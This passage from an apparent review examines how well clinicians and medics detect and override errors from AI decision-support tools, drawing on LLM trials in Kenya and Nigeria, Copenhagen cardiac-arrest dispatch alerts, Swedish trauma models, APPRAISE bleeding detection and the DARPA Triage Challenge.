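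Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't demonstrate a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group.

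Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have missed the referral without AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in 284 cases.

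Since nearly all the alerts were sound, most of the unjustified choices must have come from clinicians ignoring good advice or following it only in part, rather than from accepting bad advice. These totals don't show how many of the 42 bad alerts the clinicians followed, and 42 is too few to estimate a detection rate precisely.

Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on alerts. It also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation, the group a medic would most often treat.

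### Deciding first does not guarantee good choices

A user who has already made a plan still has to work out which advice improves it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers examined 660 real patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised the plan after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined the same patients separately and provided all the treatment, so the AI's advice could not harm anyone.

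The model suggested almost four changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's own plan, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The workers had been told in training that the advice might be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. They followed about 37% of the changes that brought their plan closer and 34% of those that moved it further away.

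These two percentages are nearly the same, so the workers were hardly filtering the advice. They did better with general advice, such as care instructions, following 34% of the helpful suggestions and 11% of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests, they followed 48% of the helpful suggestions and 45% of the unhelpful ones. The measure is rough, because another language model classified the suggestions and a single physician's plan isn't always right. Still, the results suggest that deciding first protects people from bad advice only if they know enough to defend their decision.

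When asked after each patient, the workers said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an AI error in only 0.5%, perhaps partly because reporting one meant writing an explanation. But in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 56% agreed that the AI sometimes made errors. A medic's tablet should therefore make errors easy to report, for example with a single tap and an explanation later.

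Correct advice can also lead to a wrong action. In one case, a worker received advice from the model to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. Academic doctors who only read the notes of 59 selected patients clearly preferred the revised plans. This gap is a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan ratings, which also relied on written records. For an army exercise, the better judge is someone who has examined the casualty or knows which injuries the actor is portraying.

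### Stated confidence and the option to give no answer

A confidence figure could help a medic decide which outputs to check. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi's team proposes giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Suppose a medic has ten minutes to check ten casualties, and the tool is unsure about three of them. The medic could spend 30 seconds on each of the other seven and a little over two minutes on each doubtful one. This would leave more time to reconsider the answers most likely to be wrong.

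Spending less time checking confident outputs works only if the tool's confidence matches its accuracy. If the tool is confidently wrong about a casualty, that person gets the shortest check. Rastogi's team therefore advises against reducing the time for confident outputs to zero. For a medic, the minimum check should include at least one sign the tool didn't measure, such as blood on the clothing.

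Medics also need to know what to do with the figure. When Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed physicians while designing their display, some found risk levels alone hard to interpret. One said a "medium risk" label didn't make clear whether the system was recommending the treatment. An instruction such as "check the pulse before accepting" may be more useful in the field than "72% confident".

A medic's confidence is a poor guide to how much the AI has influenced them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, pathology staff relied more on the AI under time pressure, but their average confidence hardly changed, going from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

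When the data are too poor for a useful answer, the tool can abstain from giving one. If the finger sensor has slipped, for example, a tablet could display "no category, examine the casualty". This message directs the medic to the casualty without suggesting a category that could anchor their judgment, but it also leaves them with the work the tool was meant to save.

Whether abstention reduces errors depends on how well the medic does alone. If the tool would be wrong about 40 of 100 difficult casualties, a medic supervising it would make about 26 wrong decisions, given the detection and false override rates from the first worked example. Abstention is safer only if the medic would make fewer than that alone. This is plausible if the problem is a loose sensor, because the medic can count the casualty's breaths, but less plausible if the casualty has an unusual internal injury.

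Abstention can also fail when the medic has no time to respond. If the tablet is uncertain and leaves three of ten casualties without a category, the medic needs a rule for where to place them in the evacuation queue. Placing them at the back would undertriage any who are seriously injured, so they should stay near the front until someone has examined them.

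## Evidence from emergency calls and ambulances

Ambulance services and emergency call centres have run predictive software alongside the care of real patients since at least 2010. Their results cover three separate questions: whether the AI was accurate, whether staff acted on its output, and whether they caught its errors. An accurate tool may change nothing because staff ignore it or had already noticed what it reports. Evidence that staff often act on a tool's output doesn't by itself show whether they would reject that output when it was wrong.

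### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops, the dispatcher who answers the call has to recognise it, send help and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest at Copenhagen's emergency call centre between September 2018 and December 2019. The software is now old, but the trial compared what staff did with and without an alert, which few studies of emergency AI have done.

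One model transcribed the call, and another used the transcript to estimate the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest, updating it every second. Once the probability passed a set limit, a prominent alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the job. They could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reasons for its predictions.

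The researchers randomly showed the alert in about half of the flagged calls and hid it in the rest. They used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to confirm which patients had been in cardiac arrest, and analysed 654 of the calls about those patients.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
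| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Alerts appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest.

Part of the explanation is that dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had flagged, compared with 77.5% of arrests in general. The two figures cover somewhat different calls, but they suggest that the software and the dispatchers struggled with the same ones, plausibly because both depended on what the caller said. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible with only 9.5% of the flagged arrests left to recognise. A smaller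 benefit remains possible, and by a rough calculation from the counts it could be as high as seven points.

Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because only 17.8% were correct. A dispatcher who acted on one would usually send a physician to someone whose heart was still beating. The researchers concluded that they should have trained dispatchers more and that the software needed to raise fewer false alarms. In 22 of the 318 calls, the dispatcher missed a real arrest while a correct alert was on the screen.

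If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised another 54 arrests across both groups but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. Urgent ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. That increase might be acceptable in a city with spare ambulances, but elsewhere it would delay help for other patients.

Dispatchers who saw the alerts agreed with 93% of the correct ones, but dispatchers who never saw them reached the same conclusion in 90.5% of calls. A log of only the calls with visible alerts would therefore have been misleading, because most of the apparent compliance was dispatchers doing their normal job.

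The trial can't show whether dispatchers took the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no cardiac arrest. The researchers randomised only calls that the software had flagged, which left out the 15% of arrests it missed. Dispatchers also had little reason to find a missing alert reassuring, because the researchers hid half of the alerts and server problems kept the software from processing a quarter of all calls. In routine use, with every alert visible and a reliable server, dispatchers could find a missing alert more reassuring.

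### Newer tools for calls and triage notes

Some US ambulance agencies now use AI at the dispatch stage, according to clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues. One emergency medical technician (EMT, a field provider with less training than a paramedic) complained that such a tool "ends up asking a few simple, really basic questions". This is one person's experience and doesn't measure accuracy. A more general problem for predictions based on calls is that information can become distorted on its way from the caller to the crew, as 19 of the 25 clinicians described. One had repeatedly arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest.

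The crew can correct such an error as soon as they see the patient. But if an AI tool has used the same poor information to set the ambulance's priority, they can correct it only after the delay. To check a low score sooner, a dispatcher has to ask the caller something new, such as whether the patient is breathing normally.

Lapidus, Jóhannsson and colleagues (2024) report in an abstract from *London Trauma Conference 2024* that they trained a language model on triage notes about 3,317 trauma patients at a Stockholm hospital. Ambulance staff or triage nurses had written the notes, which were typically one to three sentences long. The model then used notes about 585 other patients to estimate whether each was severely injured.

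The model flagged 78% of the severely injured, compared with 27% for the hospital's existing criteria for calling a full trauma team. However, it also flagged 51% of the other patients, compared with 20% for the criteria. The researchers tested the model on stored notes, so they did not observe what staff would do with its predictions. A nurse supervising it would have to decide which of many alarms to dismiss, much as the Copenhagen dispatchers did.

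### On Scene Injury Severity Prediction

Another Swedish group is developing On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP), a tool that estimates whether an injured person older than 15 has severe injuries, to help the ambulance crew at the scene decide on treatment and choose a hospital. In *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage* (2025), Bakidou, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues worked out how the tool should fit into ambulance work and what its screen should show.

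The model uses 13 pieces of information. Six may be available before the crew reaches the patient: age, gender, season, how the injury happened, whether it was intentional, and the ambulance's response time. The crew adds the other seven at the scene: breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, movement in response to commands or pain, location of injuries, main type of injury, any airway treatment, and whether the patient has had a cardiac arrest.

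The model's output is "severely injured", "not severely injured" or "unsure". Each health service would decide how confident the model must be to give one of the first two answers. A high confidence threshold should prevent some wrong predictions, but the crew may then get no prediction until they have examined the patient.

To find out what users wanted, the researchers held a seven-hour workshop with eight people, three of whom were co-authors. The participants were three people who had worked in ambulance crews, two ambulance physicians, a trauma surgeon and two people from industry. They discussed two cases, a pedestrian hit by a car and an elderly person who had fallen at home. They found the fall a more interesting case for AI, because staff often can't tell at first whether such a patient is seriously ill.

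The participants insisted that ambulance staff should make the decisions, partly because someone might enter wrong information. They wanted the tool to run in the background, update its prediction as new data arrived and alert them to changes. They didn't want a lot of extra information on the screen.

OSISP has no formal procedure for cases where the crew and the model disagree. The crew is expected to examine the patient more thoroughly and then decide. One participant said a different opinion from the tool would be a sign of having missed something, but added, "if it thinks the same as me, then it's just driving". A crew that worked this way would catch an error only if it led to a disagreement.

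That is a serious limitation because much of the model's information comes from the crew. Suppose a paramedic notices an elderly woman's bruised wrist but not her tender abdomen, and enters only the wrist. The model predicts "not severely injured", and the paramedic takes this as independent support for a low priority, even though the prediction is based on the paramedic's own incomplete entry. Workshop participants particularly wanted support when lowering a patient's priority, which is also where false agreement could do the most harm.

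The proposed screen may help with this. It lists the facts that count for and against severe injury, shows whether the patient's values were rare in the training data, and ranks missing information by how much it could change the prediction. The ranking might show a paramedic that nobody has measured the blood pressure. But it can't reveal an injury the paramedic overlooked, because the tool treats the injury field as complete once someone has filled it in.

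Bakidou and colleagues haven't yet tested the new screen with users. They warn that all this information could add to the crew's workload, and that beginners might spend more time navigating the screen and then rely on the tool too much. They found only one other group, in the Netherlands, that had turned a trauma prediction model into a decision support tool and tested it prospectively. They also cite a study in which recommending a destination for each patient reduced undertriage, but we can't tell from that reduction alone how often crews rejected wrong recommendations.

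### APPRAISE and the detection of major bleeding

The US Army's APPRAISE software checks a patient's vital signs for evidence of major bleeding. Liu, Khitrov and colleagues tested it on two Boston air ambulances between 2010 and 2012 (*Automated Analysis of Vital Signs to Identify Patients with Substantial Bleeding*, 2015). It ran on a rugged computer connected to the ordinary patient monitor, so the crew had nothing to enter.

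The software first discarded readings that seemed unreliable, partly by comparing the heart rate from the blood pressure cuff with the one from the heart tracing. It then averaged the results of several formulas, each using a different combination of heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and pulse pressure (the gap between the upper and lower blood pressure). If one of these signs was missing, the software could leave out the formulas that needed it.

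The last step was a sequential probability ratio test, which combines evidence over time. For each new result, the test calculates how much more likely that result is if the patient is bleeding than if not, and multiplies this ratio by the earlier ones. If each result is twice as likely in a bleeding patient and the limit for an alert is 10, the running product goes from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, so the alert comes with the fourth result. With an update every two minutes, as in APPRAISE, that takes several minutes. The test reduces false alarms but adds some delay, so the lack of an alert early in a flight shouldn't reassure a medic.

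The researchers compared the alerts with how much blood each patient received in the first 24 hours. They studied 209 Boston patients during real flights and replayed older recordings from 646 patients in Houston.

| | Boston, during flights | Houston, from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for patients who later received at least 9 units of red blood cells | 7 of 9 (78%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Alert for patients who received none | 17 of 178 (10%) | 79 of 571 (14%) |

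Across both groups, the software flagged 26 of the 34 patients with the largest transfusions, while a systolic blood pressure below 90 at any point in the flight identified only 17. But Boston had only nine such patients, too few for a precise estimate. About half of the Boston patients were being transferred from another hospital, so the flights aren't a close match for battlefield evacuation. The researchers also excluded patients who died before admission, some of whom may have been bleeding heavily.

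The researchers hid the alerts from Boston's crews because the software was still unproven and they wanted to protect patients from its mistakes. The study therefore measured the software's accuracy under realistic conditions but couldn't measure whether crews would act on an alert or reject a false one.

Of the 31 Boston patients who triggered an alert, 17 received no blood. Some of these alerts may still have been useful, because flagged patients who needed no blood had worse injuries on average than unflagged ones. They may have lost blood and then stopped bleeding. A supervising medic who dismissed such an alert would be correct by the study's reference standard but could still overlook a seriously injured patient.

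The patients the software missed generally had no low blood pressure during the flight, so a medic who checked the software against the monitor would probably have missed them too. Alerts also disappeared for nine patients. Six of them had received no blood in hospital, but the other three were bleeding and had been given blood on the way. A medic therefore can't assume that an alert was false because it disappeared after a transfusion.

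Liu and colleagues suggest that an alert should come with a short checklist reminding the medic to look for bleeding that pressure can stop and for air trapped in the chest, which can also disturb the circulation. All three patients who had a needle put into the chest to release air had triggered an alert, including one who needed no blood. The checklist would have the medic look for the cause of the alert instead of only accepting or rejecting bleeding as the explanation.

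The researchers also hope the software will let crews watch the monitor less and the patient more. That would be useful, but it could also increase automation bias.

The Army has since developed a phone version, the APPRAISE Hemorrhage Risk Index (APPRAISE-HRI). *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) describes an algorithm that needs only heart rate and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. According to Innolitics, a site that republishes US regulatory records, the app receives these readings wirelessly from a patient monitor and shows a risk level of I, II or III, which it updates every minute.

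A level II result, the middle level, is little help in judging whether a casualty is bleeding. In the Army's data, bleeding patients were 0.18 times as likely as other patients to be placed in level I and 0.70 times as likely to be placed in level II. If 10 of 100 casualties are bleeding, the chance that a given casualty is bleeding falls to about 2% after a level I result, but only to about 7% after a level II result. A medic who sees "II" should examine the casualty as if the app had given no answer.

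The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the APPRAISE-HRI app on 5 April 2024. The FDA (2022) classes it as an "adjunctive hemodynamic indicator with decision point", which is software that supplements other information about a patient's circulation. Such devices must carry a warning that they are only a supplement, and Innolitics lists APPRAISE-HRI as the only one cleared so far. The app is for military health care providers to screen US service members, and its stated purpose excludes diagnosing casualties or directing their treatment. The clearance allows the Army to license the app for military use, according to the U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, but it isn't evidence that medics can tell when the app is wrong.

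### Heart tracings and the cardiologist's second look

Ambulance care already separates the early warning from the final decision. Before the patient arrives, many hospitals call in the team that opens blocked heart arteries if a heart tracing taken in the ambulance shows signs of a major heart attack. Liu and colleagues note that this saves time, and that cardiologists still make their own assessment before the procedure.

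The same arrangement would suit software that reads the tracing. A paramedic could send the tracing and the software's reading, the hospital could start preparing, and the cardiologist could check both before anyone put a tube into the patient's artery. A false alarm would take up some of the team's time but wouldn't normally lead to an unnecessary procedure. The cardiologist would also have better evidence than the paramedic had at first, including the tracing and the patient in person.

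This protects patients only from false alarms. If the software labels a dangerous tracing as normal and the paramedic agrees, nobody calls the team and the cardiologist may never see the tracing. To guard against missed heart attacks, a service also has to send some "normal" tracings for review, for example when the patient has chest pain. Even then, expert review does not always catch errors, as the study of irregular heartbeats mentioned earlier shows.

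Hospitals could treat bleeding alerts in the same way. Staff could warm the room and thaw plasma when they receive an alert from the aircraft, but wait to decide whether to transfuse or operate until a physician has examined the patient. This arrangement is less useful to a medic far from a hospital, who may have to decide about the transfusion alone.

### What ambulance staff think they could check

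Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 EMTs, four advanced EMTs and nine paramedics in mid-2025. Few used AI during emergencies, so most of their answers were about tools they imagined. The answers are more useful for showing where medics' checks of AI might fail than for estimating how often they would.

The clinicians knew that a dispatcher's description could be wrong, so they assessed each patient for themselves. They could get a second opinion from their partner, a supervisor or a physician on the phone. These habits could also help them catch AI errors that are visible at the scene, such as failing to detect that a patient is combative or misinterpreting a dark video.

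They worried more about errors that would be hard to notice. Nineteen of the 25 raised concerns about inaccurate or invented answers, and ten about wrong or missing data. One paramedic pointed out that the user might leave out a vital sign or phrase a question misleadingly. The user would then be checking an answer based on their own mistake. Nine mentioned bias, including the danger that software trained mostly on men's heart attacks would miss the symptoms in women.

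Four clinicians thought AI might take too long to use in the field, especially if they had to verify its answers elsewhere. Clinicians needed their eyes and hands for the patient, and also for nearly all of the equipment they already carried. Nine worried about who would be liable, and one expected to be held responsible for following a wrong protocol that an AI had recommended.

In one incident, a paramedic in a remote area wanted a helicopter for a critical patient, but another paramedic who was still on the way said not to launch it. The first paramedic was best placed to assess the patient but did not have the final say, and could only pass on findings through a third person. An AI score sent over the same link could have settled the disagreement or made it worse, depending on whether it was right and whose judgement it supported. Neither paramedic could have used it to replace an examination.

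The clinicians did want help with some tasks, and suggested that AI could check a drug and dose before they gave it, particularly at the end of a long shift. But the researchers had asked them to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate, so this doesn't show they would be willing or able to supervise one that makes mistakes. For the most urgent patients, Hou and colleagues recommend that AI collect data silently and not ask the crew to evaluate anything. This avoids distracting the crew, who may have no attention left for checking.

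### Which studies recorded overrides

| Study | Did working staff see the AI's output? | Did the researchers record overrides and whether they were correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues, emergency calls | Yes, in half of the flagged calls | They recorded ignored alerts and knew which alerts were right, but didn't report how well dispatchers rejected false ones |
| Lapidus and colleagues, triage notes | No | No |
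| Bakidou and colleagues, OSISP | No, only a design workshop | No |
| Liu and colleagues, APPRAISE | No, the output was hidden | No |
| Hou and colleagues, interviews | Rarely during emergencies | No |

The Copenhagen trial came closest to measuring whether working staff catch an AI's errors. The software raised 4,283 false alerts, 2,122 in the group where dispatchers could see them and 2,161 in the group where they couldn't. But the researchers had planned to leave false alerts out of the main analysis because they were studying whether dispatchers recognised real cardiac arrests.

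They report that 1,519 of the patients behind these false alerts received less than the full cardiac arrest response. The other 2,764, nearly two-thirds, received the full response even though they weren't in confirmed cardiac arrest. The software can't be blamed for all of these full responses, because in about half of the calls the dispatcher never saw the alert. A full response may also have been sensible for someone who was unconscious or barely breathing.

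The missing figure is the share of calls in each group that got a full response. If dispatchers sent a full response to 60% of the calls with a hidden false alert and 69% of those with a visible one, the alert would have misled them in about nine calls out of 100. If the shares were equal, dispatchers would have been resisting the false alerts. With more than 2,000 calls in each group, even a difference of three or four percentage points would probably have been distinguishable from chance.

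## Mass-casualty triage by robots, sensors and delegated algorithms

Ambulance tools such as APPRAISE assess patients the crew has already reached. After a bombing or a plane crash, medics first have to find the casualties, and the most badly injured may be out of sight. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run a three-year contest for drones and ground robots that find casualties and label them before a medic gets there. Researchers in a second DARPA programme studied when medics would hand the triage decision to an algorithm. The published results of both programmes cover speed and trust in some detail but don't include a detection rate.

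### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The DARPA Triage Challenge ran from November 2023 to November 2026. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describe the first few minutes of a mass-casualty incident, when there are too many casualties for responders to assess each one promptly. Teams send in drones and ground robots, which must locate the casualties and judge their injuries from a distance. The robots may not touch anyone or clear rubble. Actors and manikins play the casualties, so none of the robots' results come from real patients.

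Medics now examine every casualty by hand. In *DARPA Triage Challenge* (2026), Jeremy Pamplin, the physician and retired Army colonel who manages the contest, says it aims to have medics examine only the priority casualties by hand. This would save time, but it would also make undertriage harder to catch, because medics may never visit a casualty whom the robots rank too low.

### From camera image to coloured pin

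RoboScout, the University of Maryland team that won the finals, uses drones and three four-legged robots, or "dogs". According to UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*, a Polish-language summary of an Ars Technica report, the drones cover open ground with colour and thermal cameras while the dogs search buildings and look under vehicles. A camera on each dog records tiny colour changes in a casualty's face, and software uses them to estimate heart rate. A 3D camera tracks chest movement to measure breathing.

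The dogs also carry microphones, loudspeakers and a language model. At an exercise reported by the university's news service (Tucker, 2026), one dog asked a bloodied role player to move her arms. Whether a casualty answers and moves helps show how alert they are.

A reading can be accurate enough for the contest and still lead to the wrong triage category. According to Pamplin, DARPA accepted a heart rate within three beats per minute of the true value in the 2025 event, and a breathing rate within five breaths per minute. Under START, anyone who breathes more than 30 times a minute goes in the red group. If a casualty breathes 28 times a minute and the robot reports 32, the reading passes but can wrongly put the casualty in the red group.

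Software then has to combine these observations into one judgement about the casualty. RoboScout's leader, the aerospace engineer Derek Paley, says his team's "inference engine" deduces triage status, evacuation priority and conditions the robots can't observe (Herschbach (2026)). A rival team has published a fuller account of how this kind of inference works.

### A Bayesian network for triage

Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, describe the system that Team Chiron took to the first contest event in 2024. Separate AI models each looked for particular signs, such as severe bleeding or a head wound, and reported a category. A Bayesian network then combined the reports. Such a network is a diagram of findings, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each finding. The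 probability of any complete description of a casualty is the product of the probabilities of its findings, each given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

The team had no suitable data on mass-casualty incidents to learn these probabilities from, so it based them on the judgment of three experts, each with more than ten years of field experience in emergency medicine. When the experts said that one finding almost always caused another, such as a leg amputation causing severe bleeding, the engineers entered a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. They gave moderate links 0.4 to 0.6, and set the probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7. The experts then reviewed the draft and challenged its logic, an example of the pre-deployment checks described earlier.

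The network can also work backwards from an effect to its cause. Suppose a robot's camera shows that a man's eyes are closed but doesn't show the back of his head. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 casualties have a head wound, and that 20% of those without one have closed eyes. Using Chiron's 0.7, we can calculate that 14 of the 100 have both a head wound and closed eyes, and 16 have closed eyes but no head wound. The man's chance of a head wound rises from 20% to 14 in 30, or 47%. If he also fails to answer a question, a head wound may become the most likely explanation, and the system will then report one even though it doesn't appear on any camera.

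Rusiecki and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated casualties in two scenarios, with nine findings to report for each. They left out a third scenario because the hardware failed.

| | Separate AI models alone | With the Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Right findings | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong findings | 30 | 75 |
| Findings left blank | 125 | 9 |
| Right findings as a share of all 180 | 14% | 53% |
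| Right findings as a share of those reported | About 46% | 56% |

The network gave almost four times as many right findings, but also two and a half times as many wrong ones because it filled in most of the blanks. A medic who sees a blank beside "head" is prompted to look at the head, but has a reason not to if the entry is "normal". Because the list averages nearly four wrong findings per casualty, a medic would do better to treat each finding as something to check.

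Accuracy also varied between findings. The system with the network correctly assessed breathing distress in 16 of 20 casualties, severe bleeding in 12 and speech in seven. The published totals don't separate missed bleeding from false reports of it, although a medic would need to know which is more common.

The network can also spread an error from one finding to others. It treated every category it received as certain, partly because the separate models came from different groups and gave no confidence figures. If a camera model misclassified a folded leg as an amputation, the network would also rate severe bleeding as very likely. The medic would then see two alarming findings that seem to support each other but come from the same error. Rusiecki and colleagues plan to include confidence figures in later versions.

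The 53% refers to individual findings, and a triage category can be right even when some of the findings behind it are wrong. If the system reports severe bleeding in a casualty whose real problem is a blocked airway, the red label is correct, but the medic may arrive ready to apply a tourniquet.

Chiron came fourth of 11 teams in 2024, and the technology has since advanced. At the 2025 event the leading team, DART, scored 728 points and Chiron 357. DARPA added points for correctly identified injury components and subtracted penalties for wrong submissions, so the scores can't be converted into percentages to compare with the 53%. Performance depended heavily on the scene, as DART earned 536 of its points on one course and only 192 on the other.

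### What the medic sees

In the summer of 2026, RoboScout demonstrated its system at a simulated 13-vehicle pile-up in Virginia with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three dogs searched the scene for ten minutes while two medics waited at the side with tablets. Pins appeared on the medics' maps, red for casualties in great need, yellow for those in lesser need and black for the dead.

Tucker followed James Martin, a medic with 19 years of experience. Martin first saw a yellow pin that had no images yet, then a red one with reports of heavy bleeding, breathing distress and an amputation. The casualty's eyes were closed, and they were not speaking or moving. Martin and his partner each chose a numbered casualty before they ran onto the course.

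No one approved the pins before they reached the tablet, so the medics were closer to being on the loop than in the loop for the order of visits. Martin also saw a casualty's category before the evidence for it, which may have anchored his judgement before he reached the casualty.

The black pins are the most dangerous because a living person marked with one may get no visit, and nobody will discover the mistake until the medics have finished with everyone else. The label could read "no signs of life seen from a distance" until a person has checked it, which would give the medic the same information without suggesting that someone had already confirmed the death.

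Martin's second casualty was a manikin with an arm severed above the wrist. As he cut away her clothes to apply a tourniquet, blood spurted from a wound in her upper thigh. Tucker doesn't report whether the tablet had listed the thigh wound, so it's unclear whether Martin caught an omission or confirmed what the robots had already found. Martin later praised the system, particularly its live pictures, and said the casualty would have died without immediate care. The demonstration didn't include a count of wrong pins.

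The team expects medics to notice things the robots miss. In Maryland Robotics Center's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the team, says that robots miss unusual cases that weren't in their training data, while people are good at recognising them. Medics can reasonably be expected to spot an injury in plain view, but only if they get close enough to see it.

### The 2026 finals

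The finals took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. Teams first went through four "gates", which separately tested their machines on finding casualties, identifying the severely injured within five minutes, assessing injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. The best four teams could then enter the human-machine teaming lanes, where their robots worked with medics.

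The robots started first on these lanes, and the medics entered five minutes later, after reviewing the team's information. The medics could interact with the robots during the run. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* lists the five metrics that made up the score. The last column below covers whether a medic could have raised each metric by correcting a wrong label.

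| Weight | Metric | What it measures | Could a medic's correction raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Casualties treated | Share of severely injured casualties whom medics treat before they "die" | Yes, if the medic reaches the casualty in time |
| 25% | Rapid location | How quickly and accurately the machines locate casualties | No |
| 25% | Rapid triage | How quickly and accurately the machines first classify casualties | No |
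| 15% | Evacuation priority | Accuracy of the evacuation order after assessment and treatment | Possibly |
| 15% | Evacuation bonus | Whether the right casualties go on the first evacuation vehicles | Possibly |

None of the five counts how many wrong labels the medics corrected, or how many right labels they changed by mistake. A correction could affect the score only through its results, which can have other causes. Suppose ten casualties are severely injured, and the medics treat two of them in time because they ignored wrong yellow pins. The share treated rises by 20 percentage points, which adds four points to the score. The team would gain the same four points if the pins had been right and the medics had run faster.

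This makes sense in a contest for better machines, and half the score measures the machines alone. But it means a high score can't show whether the medics were an effective safeguard.

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DARPA names DART as runner-up. But DART had won the gates for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, and RoboScout only the gate for vital signs. The team with the best machine assessments at the gates therefore didn't get the best result with medics. RoboScout's medics may have corrected more errors, its tablet display may have been easier to use, or the difference may have come from the particular scenarios or from chance. A count of the labels medics corrected would have helped to decide between these explanations.

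Medics helped by RoboScout found all the casualties, while medics without robots found about half, according to a UA.News summary of Ars Technica's reporting. DARPA's list of winners doesn't include these figures. They suggest a large benefit, because a medic can't treat someone nobody has found. But a casualty can be on the map with the wrong triage colour, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the labels were or what medics did with the wrong ones.

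UA.News also reports that the team identified three casualties who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding. Medics usually can't confirm internal bleeding at the scene. In an exercise, though, the organisers decide what signs a simulated bleed produces, and a real one may look different.

RoboScout's operators used manual control for almost 40% of each run, according to the same summary. The DARPA rules allowed manual control only for navigation, such as steering a drone or positioning a camera, so the figure does not measure how often people corrected the robots' judgement. The robots had to find casualties, assess them and assign categories without human help, and the rules explicitly forbade team members to confirm or reject a proposed category. The amount of manual control also fits the scoring, which gave a team 15 extra points if its machines ran autonomously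 for at least 60% of the scenario.

The medics on the course were therefore the only people who could correct a label. After the finals, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said they had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The reported comparison supports that claim for finding casualties, but it doesn't show that the people in those teams made up for the machines' mistakes.

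DARPA could probably use its existing equipment to make the kind of count suggested earlier for army exercises. Its staff design each casualty's injuries, track every actor's location and vital signs, and follow the medics by GPS. They wouldn't need to plant wrong labels, because the machines would produce enough of them.

### Sensors for the second round of triage

In the second stage of DARPA's longer-term plan, medics would treat the most urgent casualties and then put sensors on the others, and software would predict who will need a life-saving treatment such as a blood transfusion. Teams in a separate part of the contest, the Data Competition, developed these predictions from the records of real trauma patients. The robot teams instead trained their models mostly in simulated conditions, and UA.News reports that Pamplin thinks those models still need testing on real patients' data.

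Nine teams competed in 2025. DARPA scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients needing a treatment whom the software flags and the share of other patients whom it leaves unflagged. A coin toss scores 50%. When the software had only vital signs, five teams exceeded 70% for predicting who needed a blood transfusion, and none exceeded 80%, according to Pamplin. Only two teams exceeded 70% for predicting who needed trapped air released from the chest.

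Even with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the software would give a medic many false alarms. If 10 of 100 casualties need blood, it would flag eight of them and also 18 of the 90 who don't, so only eight of its 26 alarms would be right. The medic would have to sort the alarms with little more evidence than the vital signs the software had already used.

Some teams did better when they also had details of the injury, laboratory results, and the treatments and medicines already given. One of them exceeded 80% for transfusion. Much of this information isn't available at the scene of a bus crash. The medic can supply part of it, such as where the wound is, but then the prediction depends on what the medic noticed.

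### Delegating the decision

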